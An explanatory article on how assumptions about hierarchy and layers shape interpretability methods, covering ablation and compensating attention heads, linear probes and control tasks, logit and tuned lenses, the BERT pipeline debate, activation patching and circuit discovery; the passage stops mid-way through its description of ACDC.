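# How assumptions about hierarchy shape what interpretability methods can find

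## What do hierarchy, heterarchy and recurrence mean in brains and in neural networks?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computation inside trained neural networks to try to explain how they produce their outputs. A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units, and training on examples sets the strengths of the connections between them. Nobody specifies what each unit is for, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. Most of their methods treat the network as a stack of layers through which information moves one way, and look for parts that each do one job. These methods may miss computation that doesn't fit this picture. Neuroscientists have long disagreed over a similar picture of the brain.

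Ablation, the simplest of these methods, removes or neutralizes part of a network and then reruns the network to see what changes. Researchers can wrongly conclude that a part does nothing when other parts compensate for its removal. For example, given the words "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, should continue with "Mary". Three of its attention heads (parts that copy information from one word to another) help write that name into the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three shifts the model's margin for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Eight other heads compensate for the loss, and removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

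An analyst who stopped after the first removal would have dismissed the heads that perform the task. Explaining this error requires some terms, many of which people use in different ways, especially "hierarchy".

### How a transformer works

GPT-2 is a transformer, as are nearly all large language models today. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then go through a series of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small and 96 in GPT-3.

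Much interpretability work relies on the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave of what happens there. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. So the vector at position *i* after layer *n* is a plain sum:

stream at *i* = original token vector + everything that layers 1 to *n* have added at *i*

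After the last layer, a final map turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) both add to the streams. An attention head reads from the streams at several positions, takes a weighted average, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, and writes a transformed version of it at position *i*. The term vⱼ is what the head reads at position *j*, and the weight Aᵢⱼ sets how much of it position *i* receives. The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their results independently. An MLP works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions, as *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) points out.

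*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, blocks every connection from a later position to an earlier one in the part of the model that generates text. This amounts to setting Aᵢⱼ to zero whenever *j* comes after *i*. In the example sentence, the stream at the final "to" can draw on "Mary", but not the reverse. *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) notes a practical benefit of this, which is that adding a token doesn't change the vectors for the old tokens. So within one pass, information moves only to later layers, and only to the same position or later ones.

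A language model produces text over many passes. In each pass, the model scores candidates for the next token, and the surrounding program picks one and appends it to the text. The model then runs again with that token as part of its input. The top layers' results can reach the bottom layers of the next pass only through the chosen token.

### Five senses of hierarchy

The word "hierarchy" has several meanings, so describing a stack of layers as a hierarchy requires care. Hilgetag and Goulas (2020), in *'Hierarchy' in the organization of brain networks*, found more than 2,500 publications that combine "hierarchy" with "brain" and "network", and observed that its meaning can change between papers or even within one. They distinguish four senses and mention control as another. Most of these senses have some counterpart in an artificial network.

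| Sense | In the brain | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of connections | Areas in order of the fewest steps from the eye or ear | Layer order, though shortcuts complicate it |
| Gradient of features | Properties such as neuron density that change steadily across the cortex | A steady change from layer to layer in what the activations represent |
| Progression of scales | Small units inside larger ones: cells, columns, areas, whole systems | Neurons and heads inside layers, layers inside the model |
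| Sorting by cortical layer | Areas in an order that depends on the depth at which connections start and end | None |
| Ranked control | Some regions exert strong influence over others | None by design; training might produce one |

In the table's first row, Hilgetag and Goulas rank brain areas by the shortest route from the input. This method would give every layer of a transformer the same rank, because the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The fortieth layer can therefore read the token vector as directly as the first layer can. Elhage and colleagues calculate "virtual weights" between any two layers by multiplying the output weights of the earlier one by the input weights of the later one. Layer order determines what a part could depend on, but not whether a late part uses the work of the layers just below it.

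Layer order also does not guarantee that features grow more complex with depth. A network could in principle compute complex features early and use its remaining layers for small corrections, so a claim that complexity increases with depth needs separate measurements.

"Layer" also means different things in the two fields. The cortex is a folded sheet of tissue, and its layers are strata within the thickness of that sheet, not successive stages of processing as in a neural network. Nearly every cortical area has these strata. Anatomists classify a connection as forward if it starts mostly in the upper strata and backward if it starts mostly in the deep ones. The well-known wiring diagram of the macaque visual system is based on that classification, not on a count of steps from the eye.

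Control is the hardest sense of hierarchy to carry over from brains to transformers. In the brain, some researchers put the frontmost part of the prefrontal cortex at the top because it has many outgoing connections to the other prefrontal areas. In a single pass of a transformer, the last layer can't influence any earlier layer, so the layer at the top has the least control over the others. But a later component can undo what an earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in neurons and attention heads that appear to read information from the residual stream and add its negative. Since the earlier component also determines what the later one has to work with, it isn't obvious that either ranks above the other.

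### Heterarchy

The word for such arrangements, "heterarchy", dates from 1945, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch published *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets*. Experiments in aesthetics, economics and conditioning had found subjects who preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. McCulloch took these circular preferences as evidence that the theory of value was wrong, rather than that the subjects were inconsistent, as was usually assumed.

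Suppose each option has a value on some single scale, and the higher value wins. Then the three choices require

v(A) > v(B) > v(C) > v(A),

which would make v(A) greater than itself. No assignment of numbers works, and by McCulloch's reasoning one real case is enough to show that values are not all amounts of one kind of thing.

McCulloch then asked what sort of nervous net would behave this way. Each possible act has its own circuit, and an act is chosen when its circuit inhibits the circuit of the competing act. In a hierarchy, each end inhibits all those below it, one end stands above all the rest, and the net can be drawn on a page without any lines crossing. The circular case needs one crossing on a page, and the simplest surface on which it can be drawn without one is a torus, the surface of a ring. Six neurons are enough for such a net, and no theory based on a scale of values could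 predict what an organism with this net will choose. McCulloch called this arrangement, in which no end stands above all the rest, a heterarchy of values.

In *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values*, Arbib remarks that cybernetics adopted the word "heterarchy" for structures that might look hierarchical but shouldn't be treated as such, although the dictionary defines it as rule by an alien. By the early 1970s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert were recommending heterarchical control for problem-solving programs.

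Koppang, Wenstøp and Pineda (2024), in *Neural perspectives on morality due to beguiling mechanisms*, use the everyday example of rock, paper, scissors to illustrate heterarchy. They add that heterarchy and hierarchy are compatible, since a heterarchy may contain hierarchies. For instance, one could rank all rocks by weight, but every rock would still lose to paper.

Later writers apply "heterarchy" to wiring as well as to preference. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025) calls the neocortex a heterarchy because its regions, though connected hierarchically, also work in parallel, and each has its own input from and output to structures below the cortex. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty, an artificial system built on the same plan. Connections in Monty can skip levels, and every level can issue motor commands, so the number of processing steps doesn't determine a module's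 layer. A transformer's residual stream also lets information skip layers, which makes counting steps ambiguous there too, but the transformer produces its output only at the end.

It is tempting to equate heterarchy with loops. Tsuda, Watanabe and colleagues (2022), in *On the Nature of Functional Differentiation*, come close when they suggest that the brain's recurrent connections could make its architecture heterarchical. But McCulloch took care to say that the circle in the six-neuron net is not the path of any circulating signal. It is a circle of dominance. A circuit with no loop at all can produce the same choices. Let *a*, *b* and *c* stand for the presence of each option, and use three output units:

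- choose A if *a* and not *c*
- choose B if *b* and not *a*
- choose C if *c* and not *b*

Given two options at a time, the circuit selects A over B, B over C, and C over A, but it selects nothing when given all three. Signals pass through the circuit once, in one direction.

### Localized or distributed, feedforward or recurrent

A computation is localized if a few identifiable parts perform it, and distributed if many parts perform it jointly while each does several things. It is recurrent if any part's output returns to it as later input, directly or through other parts, and feedforward otherwise. McCulloch and Pitts (1943) drew this second distinction in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, where they described the behaviour of nerve nets in propositional logic but needed more complicated logical methods for "nets containing circles".

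Whether a code is distributed or localized is separate from whether the computation is recurrent or feedforward, though people tend to conflate the two distinctions. For example, three units can hold a number from 0 to 7 in binary, with 5 represented as on-off-on. No single unit stands for 5, and the two that are active for it also help represent 1, 4 and 7. If the network only reads the number and passes it along, the code is distributed and the computation is feedforward. A single unit that feeds its output back to itself, so that it stays on permanently after a light flashes, is recurrent but localized, because removing that unit removes the memory. If the three binary units are connected so that their joint pattern advances by one at every tick, they form a counter that is both distributed and recurrent.

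In trained networks, localization is a matter of degree. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge a statement true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they replaced the activation of one neuron, out of hundreds of thousands, with the value it takes on a matching statement of the opposite truth value. The model's total margin for the right verdict fell from 7.78 to 3.67, a drop of 52.7 percent that left nearly half of the margin in place. In each of the other three models, a pair of neurons accounted for a similar share of the margin.

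### Three ways of missing a mechanism

An analysis can miss a mechanism because the method cannot express it, because the method can express it but scores it near zero, or because the method finds it but the analyst misreads the result. Each problem has a different remedy.

McCulloch's circle is an example of a mechanism that some methods cannot express. A method that gives each option one number, and predicts that the option with the larger number wins, can get at most two of the three pairs right. More data will not help, because no three numbers fit the circle. Representing it requires a different form of answer, such as a score for every pair.

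The GPT-2 heads present a different problem. Ablation can be applied to any head, but the score can misrepresent what the head does. A sum of three terms shows how. Suppose a network's output is *a* + *b* + *c*, where *a* is 1, *b* supplies whatever *a* fails to (that is, 1 − *a*), and *c* is always 0. The output is 1. If *a* is removed, *b* rises to 1 and the output stays the same. Removing only *b* or only *c* also changes nothing. All three parts therefore score zero, even though *a* produces the output, *b* is its backup and *c* contributes nothing. The output falls only when *a* and *b* are removed together.

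Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activation, output derivative and ablation effect in the intact network, so no score that depends only on those quantities can distinguish them. Their method measures each head's ablation effect twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. They evaluated the ranking by the probability that a known backup ranks above another head, where guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary one-at-a-time ablation scored 0.603, the best score from the intact model was 0.665, and their method scored 0.941. However, using the method requires already knowing which heads to remove.

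Removing several parts at once can expose backups that a test removing one part at a time would miss, but it can also miss parts that cancel each other out. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes two components that push the output in opposite directions. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removes them only as a pair could label both unimportant. The paper therefore requires the output to hold steady under every full or partial removal of the supposedly unimportant components, in any combination.

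Brain research made a similar mistake with the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. In the early 1940s, McCulloch and Garol wrote in *Cortical Origin and Distribution of Corpus Callosum and Anterior Commissure* that this band and a smaller one beside it were larger than all the pathways running up to and down from the hemispheres, yet little was known about what it did. According to *Interhemispheric relationships* (1969), Akelaitis and co-workers had examined more than two dozen patients after surgeons cut the callosum partly or completely, and had found no consistent deficit. For about two decades, the accepted view was that any symptoms came from other damage. Voneida, in *Roger Wolcott Sperry*, reports a joke that the callosum was there to keep the hemispheres from falling into each other.

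Sperry's group found the effects of cutting the corpus callosum by using a different test. Working with animals, they also cut the crossing of the optic nerves, so that each eye supplied only one hemisphere, as *A little history goes a long way* describes. Learning in one hemisphere then did not transfer to the other. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes the human equivalent. When the right hemisphere is shown "hot" and the left is shown "dog", a patient with a fully cut callosum says "dog" while the left hand draws a fire. In ordinary life both hemispheres take in much the same scene, so the missing connection has little effect. Even the more sensitive tests found no deficit in one of Bekir and colleagues' patients, who kept about a centimetre of the callosum and was tested nearly six years after surgery.

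Misreading is the subtlest failure, because the measurement itself is sound. When heads appear to step in after an ablation, the obvious reading is that they were idle and then switched on. Ahmad and colleagues argue that they were busy all along, pushing against the part that the analyst removed. To tell the two stories apart they turned the signal in the main neurons down by degrees. Their dose λ is 1 in the untouched model, 0 when the true-or-false signal is gone and −1 when the opposite signal replaces it. A part that switches on should stay flat for a while and then rise. What they found was close to a straight line,

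contribution of a part = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the part contributes when the signal is absent and γ is a fixed slope. A negative γ means that the part opposes the signal in the intact model and opposes it less as the signal fades. Take the load off one side of a balance and the other side drops, though nobody has added anything to it.

Of the 81 downstream parts that Ahmad and colleagues tested across the four models, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at the doses in between fairly well. These proportions may not be typical of language models, because the team picked parts whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth. The line also holds only between λ = 1 and λ = −1. They ran the same test on GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, the one in the opening example. Seven of the ten heads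 that their intervention could reach followed the line, all with a negative slope, so "backup" seems to be the wrong word for at least those seven.

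## What do probes and lenses assume about layers?

Unlike ablation, which damages a network to reveal what its parts do, probes and lenses leave the network intact. Researchers use them to try to read what the network's activations contain, usually one layer at a time, and then plot the results against depth. If the curve for some property rises at layer 7, the network may be working out that property there, but the rise can also come from the probe or lens itself.

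### How a linear probe works

Suppose someone wants to know whether a layer's activations show which words are nouns and which are verbs. They take sentences in which every word already has the right label, run them through the trained network, and save the vector *h* that the chosen layer produces at each word. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. Then they fit a matrix *A* and a vector *b* so that

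p = softmax(Ah + b)

gives a high probability to the right label. Each row of *A* is a direction in the space of activations, and multiplying it by *h* gives one label's score. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The last step is to test the probe on sentences that played no part in the fitting, and then to repeat everything for the next layer.

A high score has two possible explanations. The activations may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned the task by itself, for instance by recognizing each word and memorizing its usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. No network could have picked up these tags from ordinary text,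 so a probe can only get them right by memorizing. The useful number is then the difference:

selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, using both real part-of-speech tags and tags assigned to words at random. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the second one's score on the random tags shows how much it can memorize.

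The control also changed which layer looked better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. So a small difference in accuracy between two layers may have little to do with grammar.

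*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are trivial and unlike language, since the best model for them is a pure memorizer. A control task always gives "love" the same tag, although in real English the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48 percent on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

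*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probes. Researchers now also design controls for the specific shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperform this control.

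### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A lens needs no labels. At the end of a transformer, the model normalizes the last vector in the residual stream (it rescales the vector to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix *W*, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, performs the same two operations on the stream at an earlier layer *n*:

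logit lens at layer n = LayerNorm(hₙ) W

The result is a list of scores for the next token, as if the model had stopped there. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out what this leaves out. The model's real output is

LayerNorm(hₙ + everything that the later layers add) W,

so the lens amounts to setting all the later additions to zero.

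The lens works fairly well on GPT-2, where its guesses move steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. It works badly on other models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, two open language models, the lens's top token was often the word the model had just read. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was so consistently biased towards some words that its average probabilities were 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own at most layers. For comparison, a small model in the Pythia family differs from one 75 times its size by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

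Belrose and colleagues trace much of the trouble to drift: the network may represent the same feature differently at different layers. Their tuned lens corrects for this with a fitted matrix *Aₙ* and vector *bₙ* for each layer:

tuned lens at layer n = LayerNorm(Aₙhₙ + bₙ) W

Each layer's lens is trained to match the model's final probabilities, not the true next word, so it gains nothing by learning facts that the model doesn't know. A lens fitted to one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss in performance, but did worse on layers whose activations were distributed differently.

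In a toy model, the stream holds just two numbers, which the unembedding matrix treats as the scores for "cat" and "dog", in that order. At layer 5 the stream is (2, 0), and the later layers always swap the two numbers, so the model outputs "dog". At layer 5, the logit lens wrongly predicts "cat", while the tuned lens learns the swap and predicts "dog". If layer 5 was only storing the answer in different coordinates, the tuned lens is right. But if the swap is a real step in the computation, the tuned lens has carried out that step itself, and the answer seems to arrive before the network has it. The tuned lens gives the same output in both cases, so its output can't distinguish them.

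Belrose and colleagues therefore tested their lens by intervening on the model. They searched for the directions in the residual stream that most influenced the lens's output, erased each one inside the model, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens closely tracked its influence on the model (a rank correlation of 0.89). They found no direction that mattered to the lens but not to the model, though even directions with almost no influence on the lens had some effect on the model's output.

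### What the tools take for granted

Probes and lenses both treat the layer as the unit of analysis. But each layer adds to the residual stream, so finding a property at layer 10 shows only that it is present by then, and an earlier layer may have produced it. A probe applied to a single token's vector will also miss anything that can only be read from several positions together.

Linear probes and both lenses also assume that information is encoded in directions that a linear map can extract. Davies and Khakzar call this the linear subspace hypothesis in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024). The assumption is reasonable at the last layer, because the step that produces the output is linear, but they note that nothing similar pushes earlier layers to encode information linearly.

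The logit lens also assumes that all layers share the last layer's coordinates. Probes and the tuned lens don't need this assumption because researchers fit them separately at each layer.

The analyst usually also assumes that a network computes a property at the layer where the property becomes readable. Even a network with two inputs can show how this assumption fails.

### The XOR example

The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, x₁ and x₂, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a network's hidden layer has two units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

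| Bits x₁, x₂ | XOR | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe on the raw bits predicts 1 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. To get all four rows right, it would need

b ≤ 0, w₂ + b > 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the two outer ones gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. Both can't hold, so a linear probe on the input gets at most three rows right. Predicting 1 whenever x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5, for example, misses only the last row. A linear probe on the hidden layer gets all four right by predicting 1 whenever h₁ − 2h₂ is above 0.5.

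The linear probe's accuracy rises from 75 percent on the raw bits to 100 percent on the hidden layer, so it looks as if the network has a stage for XOR. A probe with two hidden units of its own can compute h₁ and h₂ from the raw bits, so it scores 100 percent on both the bits and the hidden layer, and its accuracy shows no such stage. Since the network is the same in both cases, the apparent stage came from restricting the first probe to linear functions.

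Both probes give correct results. The linear probe shows that the hidden layer has put XOR into a form that the next layer's weights could use directly. The nonlinear probe shows only that the information was already in the input, which is true of anything a network computes from its input.

### Does BERT repeat the classical pipeline?

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) makes the best-known claim about layers that rests on probes. It reports that the layers of BERT, a 2018 Google transformer that reads whole sentences in both directions, handle tasks in the same order as the pipelines common in older language software. In those pipelines, one program tagged parts of speech, another parsed the grammar, and later ones identified names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles) and decided which words refer to the same thing (coreference).

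They trained probes for eight tasks on the 24-layer version of BERT. For one measure, each probe received a weighted mix of all the layers, and the average depth of the learned weights gave a "centre of gravity". For the other, they added layers one at a time and recorded Δₙ, the improvement in the probe's score when layer *n* joined the earlier ones. The average depth of the improvement is

expected layer = Σ n·Δₙ / Σ Δₙ

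The tasks appeared across the layers in the traditional order: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles, coreference. Individual sentences often departed from this order. Given "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first labelled "toronto" as a place. They changed the label to an organization, the sports team, only after identifying "toronto" as the thing that got smoked. Tenney and colleagues also cautioned that finding a pattern with a probe doesn't show how the model uses it.

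Many researchers accepted the pipeline picture. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) used statistics to test whether the published results followed the pipeline order, which others had judged by eye. The expected layer correlated strongly with that order (0.933), but the centre of gravity correlated only weakly (0.319). With only eight tasks, the weaker correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

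They also argued that the expected layer can't be interpreted as a depth. Suppose a probe's score improves by 0.2 at layer 1, by 0.1 at layer 10 and nowhere else. The expected layer is (1 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.1) / 0.3 = 4, although the score didn't improve at layer 4. A task whose improvement is spread evenly over 24 layers gets 12.5, so it looks deeper than a task that improves early, even though its improvement has no particular location. This matters because the most semantic tasks had the most spread-out improvements. The concentration of a task's improvements correlated with the pipeline order (−0.869) nearly as strongly as the expected layer did. The largest single improvement came in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in the first layer for six of them.

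In a second 2019 study, Jawahar and colleagues had placed surface information in BERT's bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Niu and colleagues compared that order with each task's best layer using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. τ was 0.596 for all ten tasks but 0.269 without the two surface tasks, one of which is judging a sentence's length. They then built a probe called GridLoc, which learns how much weight to give each layer and each word position, and ran it with 20 random seeds. With GridLoc, τ was 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. So the surface tasks do sit in lower layers, but syntax and meaning are hard to tell apart by depth.

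The layer GridLoc selected also varied between sentences and between seeds. The word it selected varied much less, so position was a better unit of analysis than layer, at least for these tasks. When the task was to judge tense, for example, GridLoc selected the verb at nearly every layer.

Niu and colleagues called the pipeline claim "at best, inconclusive", so it could still be true. But the data are equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information being present together throughout the network.

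Some later evidence favours a rough order. *Derivational Probing* (2025) found that in BERT, small phrases such as the subject become readable at lower layers than the links between the main verb and its dependent phrases. But the paper relies on the expected layer, so the objection about spread applies to it too.

Penn, one of the critics from 2022, later co-wrote *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026), which doesn't use probes. It looks for tokens whose direction predicts the lengths of the other tokens' vectors. A token is a repelling magnet if vectors that point the same way tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long. In the early layers of five models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, the repelling magnets were mostly function words such as "the".

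They then set these vectors to zero in BERT. At layer 1, removing the repelling magnets cut accuracy at part-of-speech tagging to 6.8 percent, against 74.0 percent when they removed the same number of random tokens. Accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell less, to 61.1 percent against 77.9. At layer 12, removing the attracting magnets cut accuracy at judging reviews to 69.6 percent, against 90.4 for random tokens, but barely changed tagging accuracy. This is causal evidence that early layers matter more for grammar and late layers more for meaning, though it comes from one model and one task of each kind. It provides little evidence about the finer steps of the pipeline.

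### Where properties become readable in newer models

In newer models, probe accuracy rises and falls with depth for some properties and doesn't change much for others. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. In English, the probes identified inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, with an accuracy of around 0.9 or more at every layer. They identified a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") easily in early layers but less accurately in later ones. The drop was steepest in Turkish, where accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25.

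Selectivity was clearly positive for inflection and close to zero for the dictionary form. The near-zero result may partly reflect the control, which subtracts the ability to recognize a word, because naming a word's dictionary form depends largely on that ability. Li and Subramani also note that there are far more dictionary forms than inflections to choose from, so the difficulty of the task might be mistaken for a fading representation.

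*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a token's identity is easiest to read in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle of the network. Information about speech also rises and falls across layers. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) studied the 48-layer Gemma 4 12B. A linear probe explained none of the variation in a speaker's pitch from the model's input vectors, 93 percent at layer 4, and 24 percent at the last layer. Information about the identity of individual speech sounds peaked later than information about pitch and had mostly faded by layer 24.

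What a probe can read may also depend on what the prompt asks. According to *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), probes can read facts about a word's letters largely from its input vector, before any layer has processed it. When the prompt asks about the letters, a separate signal appears late in the network at the position where the model answers, and only this signal grows with model size. An analyst would therefore place spelling at the bottom of the network after probing only the word, but near the top after probing only the answer position.

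### Readable is not the same as used

Reading a property from a layer proves little about the property's role in the network. Suppose the XOR network's output is h₁ − h₂ instead. Across the four rows of the table, the output is then 0, 1, 1, 1, which is OR. A linear probe can still read XOR perfectly from the hidden layer, although the network never uses it.

Large models do something similar. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer identified the correct answer in 73.9 percent of the trials the model got wrong, 37 times the chance rate. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how a model represents its user's expertise. Expertise was easiest to read at layer 8, but changing the representation there had no effect on the output. The same change began to affect the output only near layer 36. The study covers one model and 28 base conversations,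 so the exact layers may not generalize. Its broader explanation is that the residual stream preserves information, so a property can stay readable through many layers that don't use it.

A layer can also affect a model's answer when probes can barely read the relevant information from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. At the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the image that contained objects, but activation patching there had no effect on the answer. At the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes could barely read the count. A researcher using only probes would therefore have located the counting in the wrong place.

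The usual gap between the two measures is less certain. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared the best layer for probing with the best layer for steering, which means pushing the activations along a direction to change the output. In three models that handle sound and images as well as text, the two were 7, 10 and 9 layers apart. But across all layers, probe accuracy and steering effect had correlations of 0.36 to 0.55, so probe accuracy gave some indication of which layers steer well, even though it was a poor guide to the best one.

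### The case for probes

Probes take little compute. Fitting one requires only labelled examples and a simple regression, and training the tuned lens for a whole model takes under an hour on a single eight-GPU machine. Causal experiments usually require rerunning the model for every part and every change, so it helps that probes can suggest where to start.

A probe also supplies the direction to test. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) finds a direction *d* that separates the languages a model might write in, and then intervenes along it. To steer, it adds a multiple of *d* to the activation. To ablate, it removes only the part of the activation that lies along *d*:

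h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d

Here *d* has length one and μ is the average activation, so the parts of the activation at right angles to *d* don't change. A control repeats the steering experiments with random directions of the same size. If the random directions change the language just as often, the effect came from disturbing the network and not from *d*.

Follow-up tests can show which parts of a probe matter to the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true-or-false probe for Gemma 2 9B into smaller features and ranked them separately by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's behaviour. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing the features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27 percent of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random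 ones flipped 1 percent. Most of what the probe relied on had little effect on the model's answers, but the probe still led to some features that the model uses.

Probes help determine what information an activation carries, which causal tests leave unclear. As *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* points out, patching shows that an activation affects the output, but not whether it carries the count itself or some intermediate signal.

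Simpler probes can be better at narrowing down which layers to investigate. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe with access to the whole activation scored at its ceiling in every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, so its scores didn't distinguish between layers. A probe limited to a single direction was informative mainly in layers 0 to 15. Intervening along that direction had its largest effect at layer 5, within that range.

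## What do circuits and attribution assume about causes?

Probes can't show whether a network uses the information they find, so researchers turn to causal methods. They change something inside the network, or estimate what a change would do, to work out how much each part affects the output. But they first have to decide what counts as a part, which inputs to study and what to replace a removed activation with, and these decisions limit what they can find.

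A network of three equations is enough to show the problem:

a = x, b = −0.8a, y = a + b

The output y receives *a* directly, and *b* then cancels most of it. At x = 1, *a* is 1, *b* is −0.8 and y is 0.2. So the direct effect of *a* on y is 1, its effect through *b* is −0.8, and its total effect is 0.2.

### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest ablation sets a part's activation to zero. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report a common objection that zero may be far from any value the part normally takes, so the damage could come from putting the network in an unnatural state. Activation patching uses a value from a real run instead.

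The researcher picks two prompts that differ in the detail of interest. One pair from Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, asks for the country of Barcelona and the country of Beijing. They run the model on the Beijing prompt and save the activation of one node *n*, which could be a neuron or part of an attention head at one token position. Then they run the Barcelona prompt with that single activation swapped in:

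effect of n = L(Barcelona run with n's Beijing value) − L(normal Barcelona run)

Here L is a metric, such as the negative log probability of "Spain".

The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of nodes, because any node with the same value in both runs scores zero. If a head recognizes that the text is a list of cities and countries, it will probably produce the same output for Barcelona and Beijing, so it will score zero under patching even if the model couldn't answer without it.

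If the reference run in the toy network is x = 0, then *a* and *b* are both zero, so patching gives the same results as zero ablation.

| Change made at x = 1 | y | Change in y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | – |
| Set *a* to 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Set *b* to 0 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Set *a* to 0 only where y reads it | −0.8 | −1 |
| Set *a* to 0 only where *b* reads it | 1 | +0.8 |

The second and third rows make *b* look four times as important as *a*, although *b* gets all its information from *a*. The score of 0.2 is still correct as a measure of exactly how much the output will change if *a* is deleted. But explaining how the network arrives at y requires the last two rows, which show the effect of changing *a* separately for each component that reads it.

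### Automated circuit discovery

Conmy and colleagues' Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) algorithm is built on this kind of one-reader test. It searches for a circuit by trying to cut each connection in the model.

To run ACDC, the user first supplies a task, such as having GPT-2 small continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The matching "corrupted" prompts use years ending in 01, so almost any number is a valid continuation. The user also supplies a threshold τ and a graph of the model, usually with attention heads and MLPs as its nodes. The graph must be acyclic, meaning that no chain of edges leads from a node back to itself. This is because ACDC works backwards from the output to the input, and a loop has no such order until it is unrolled.

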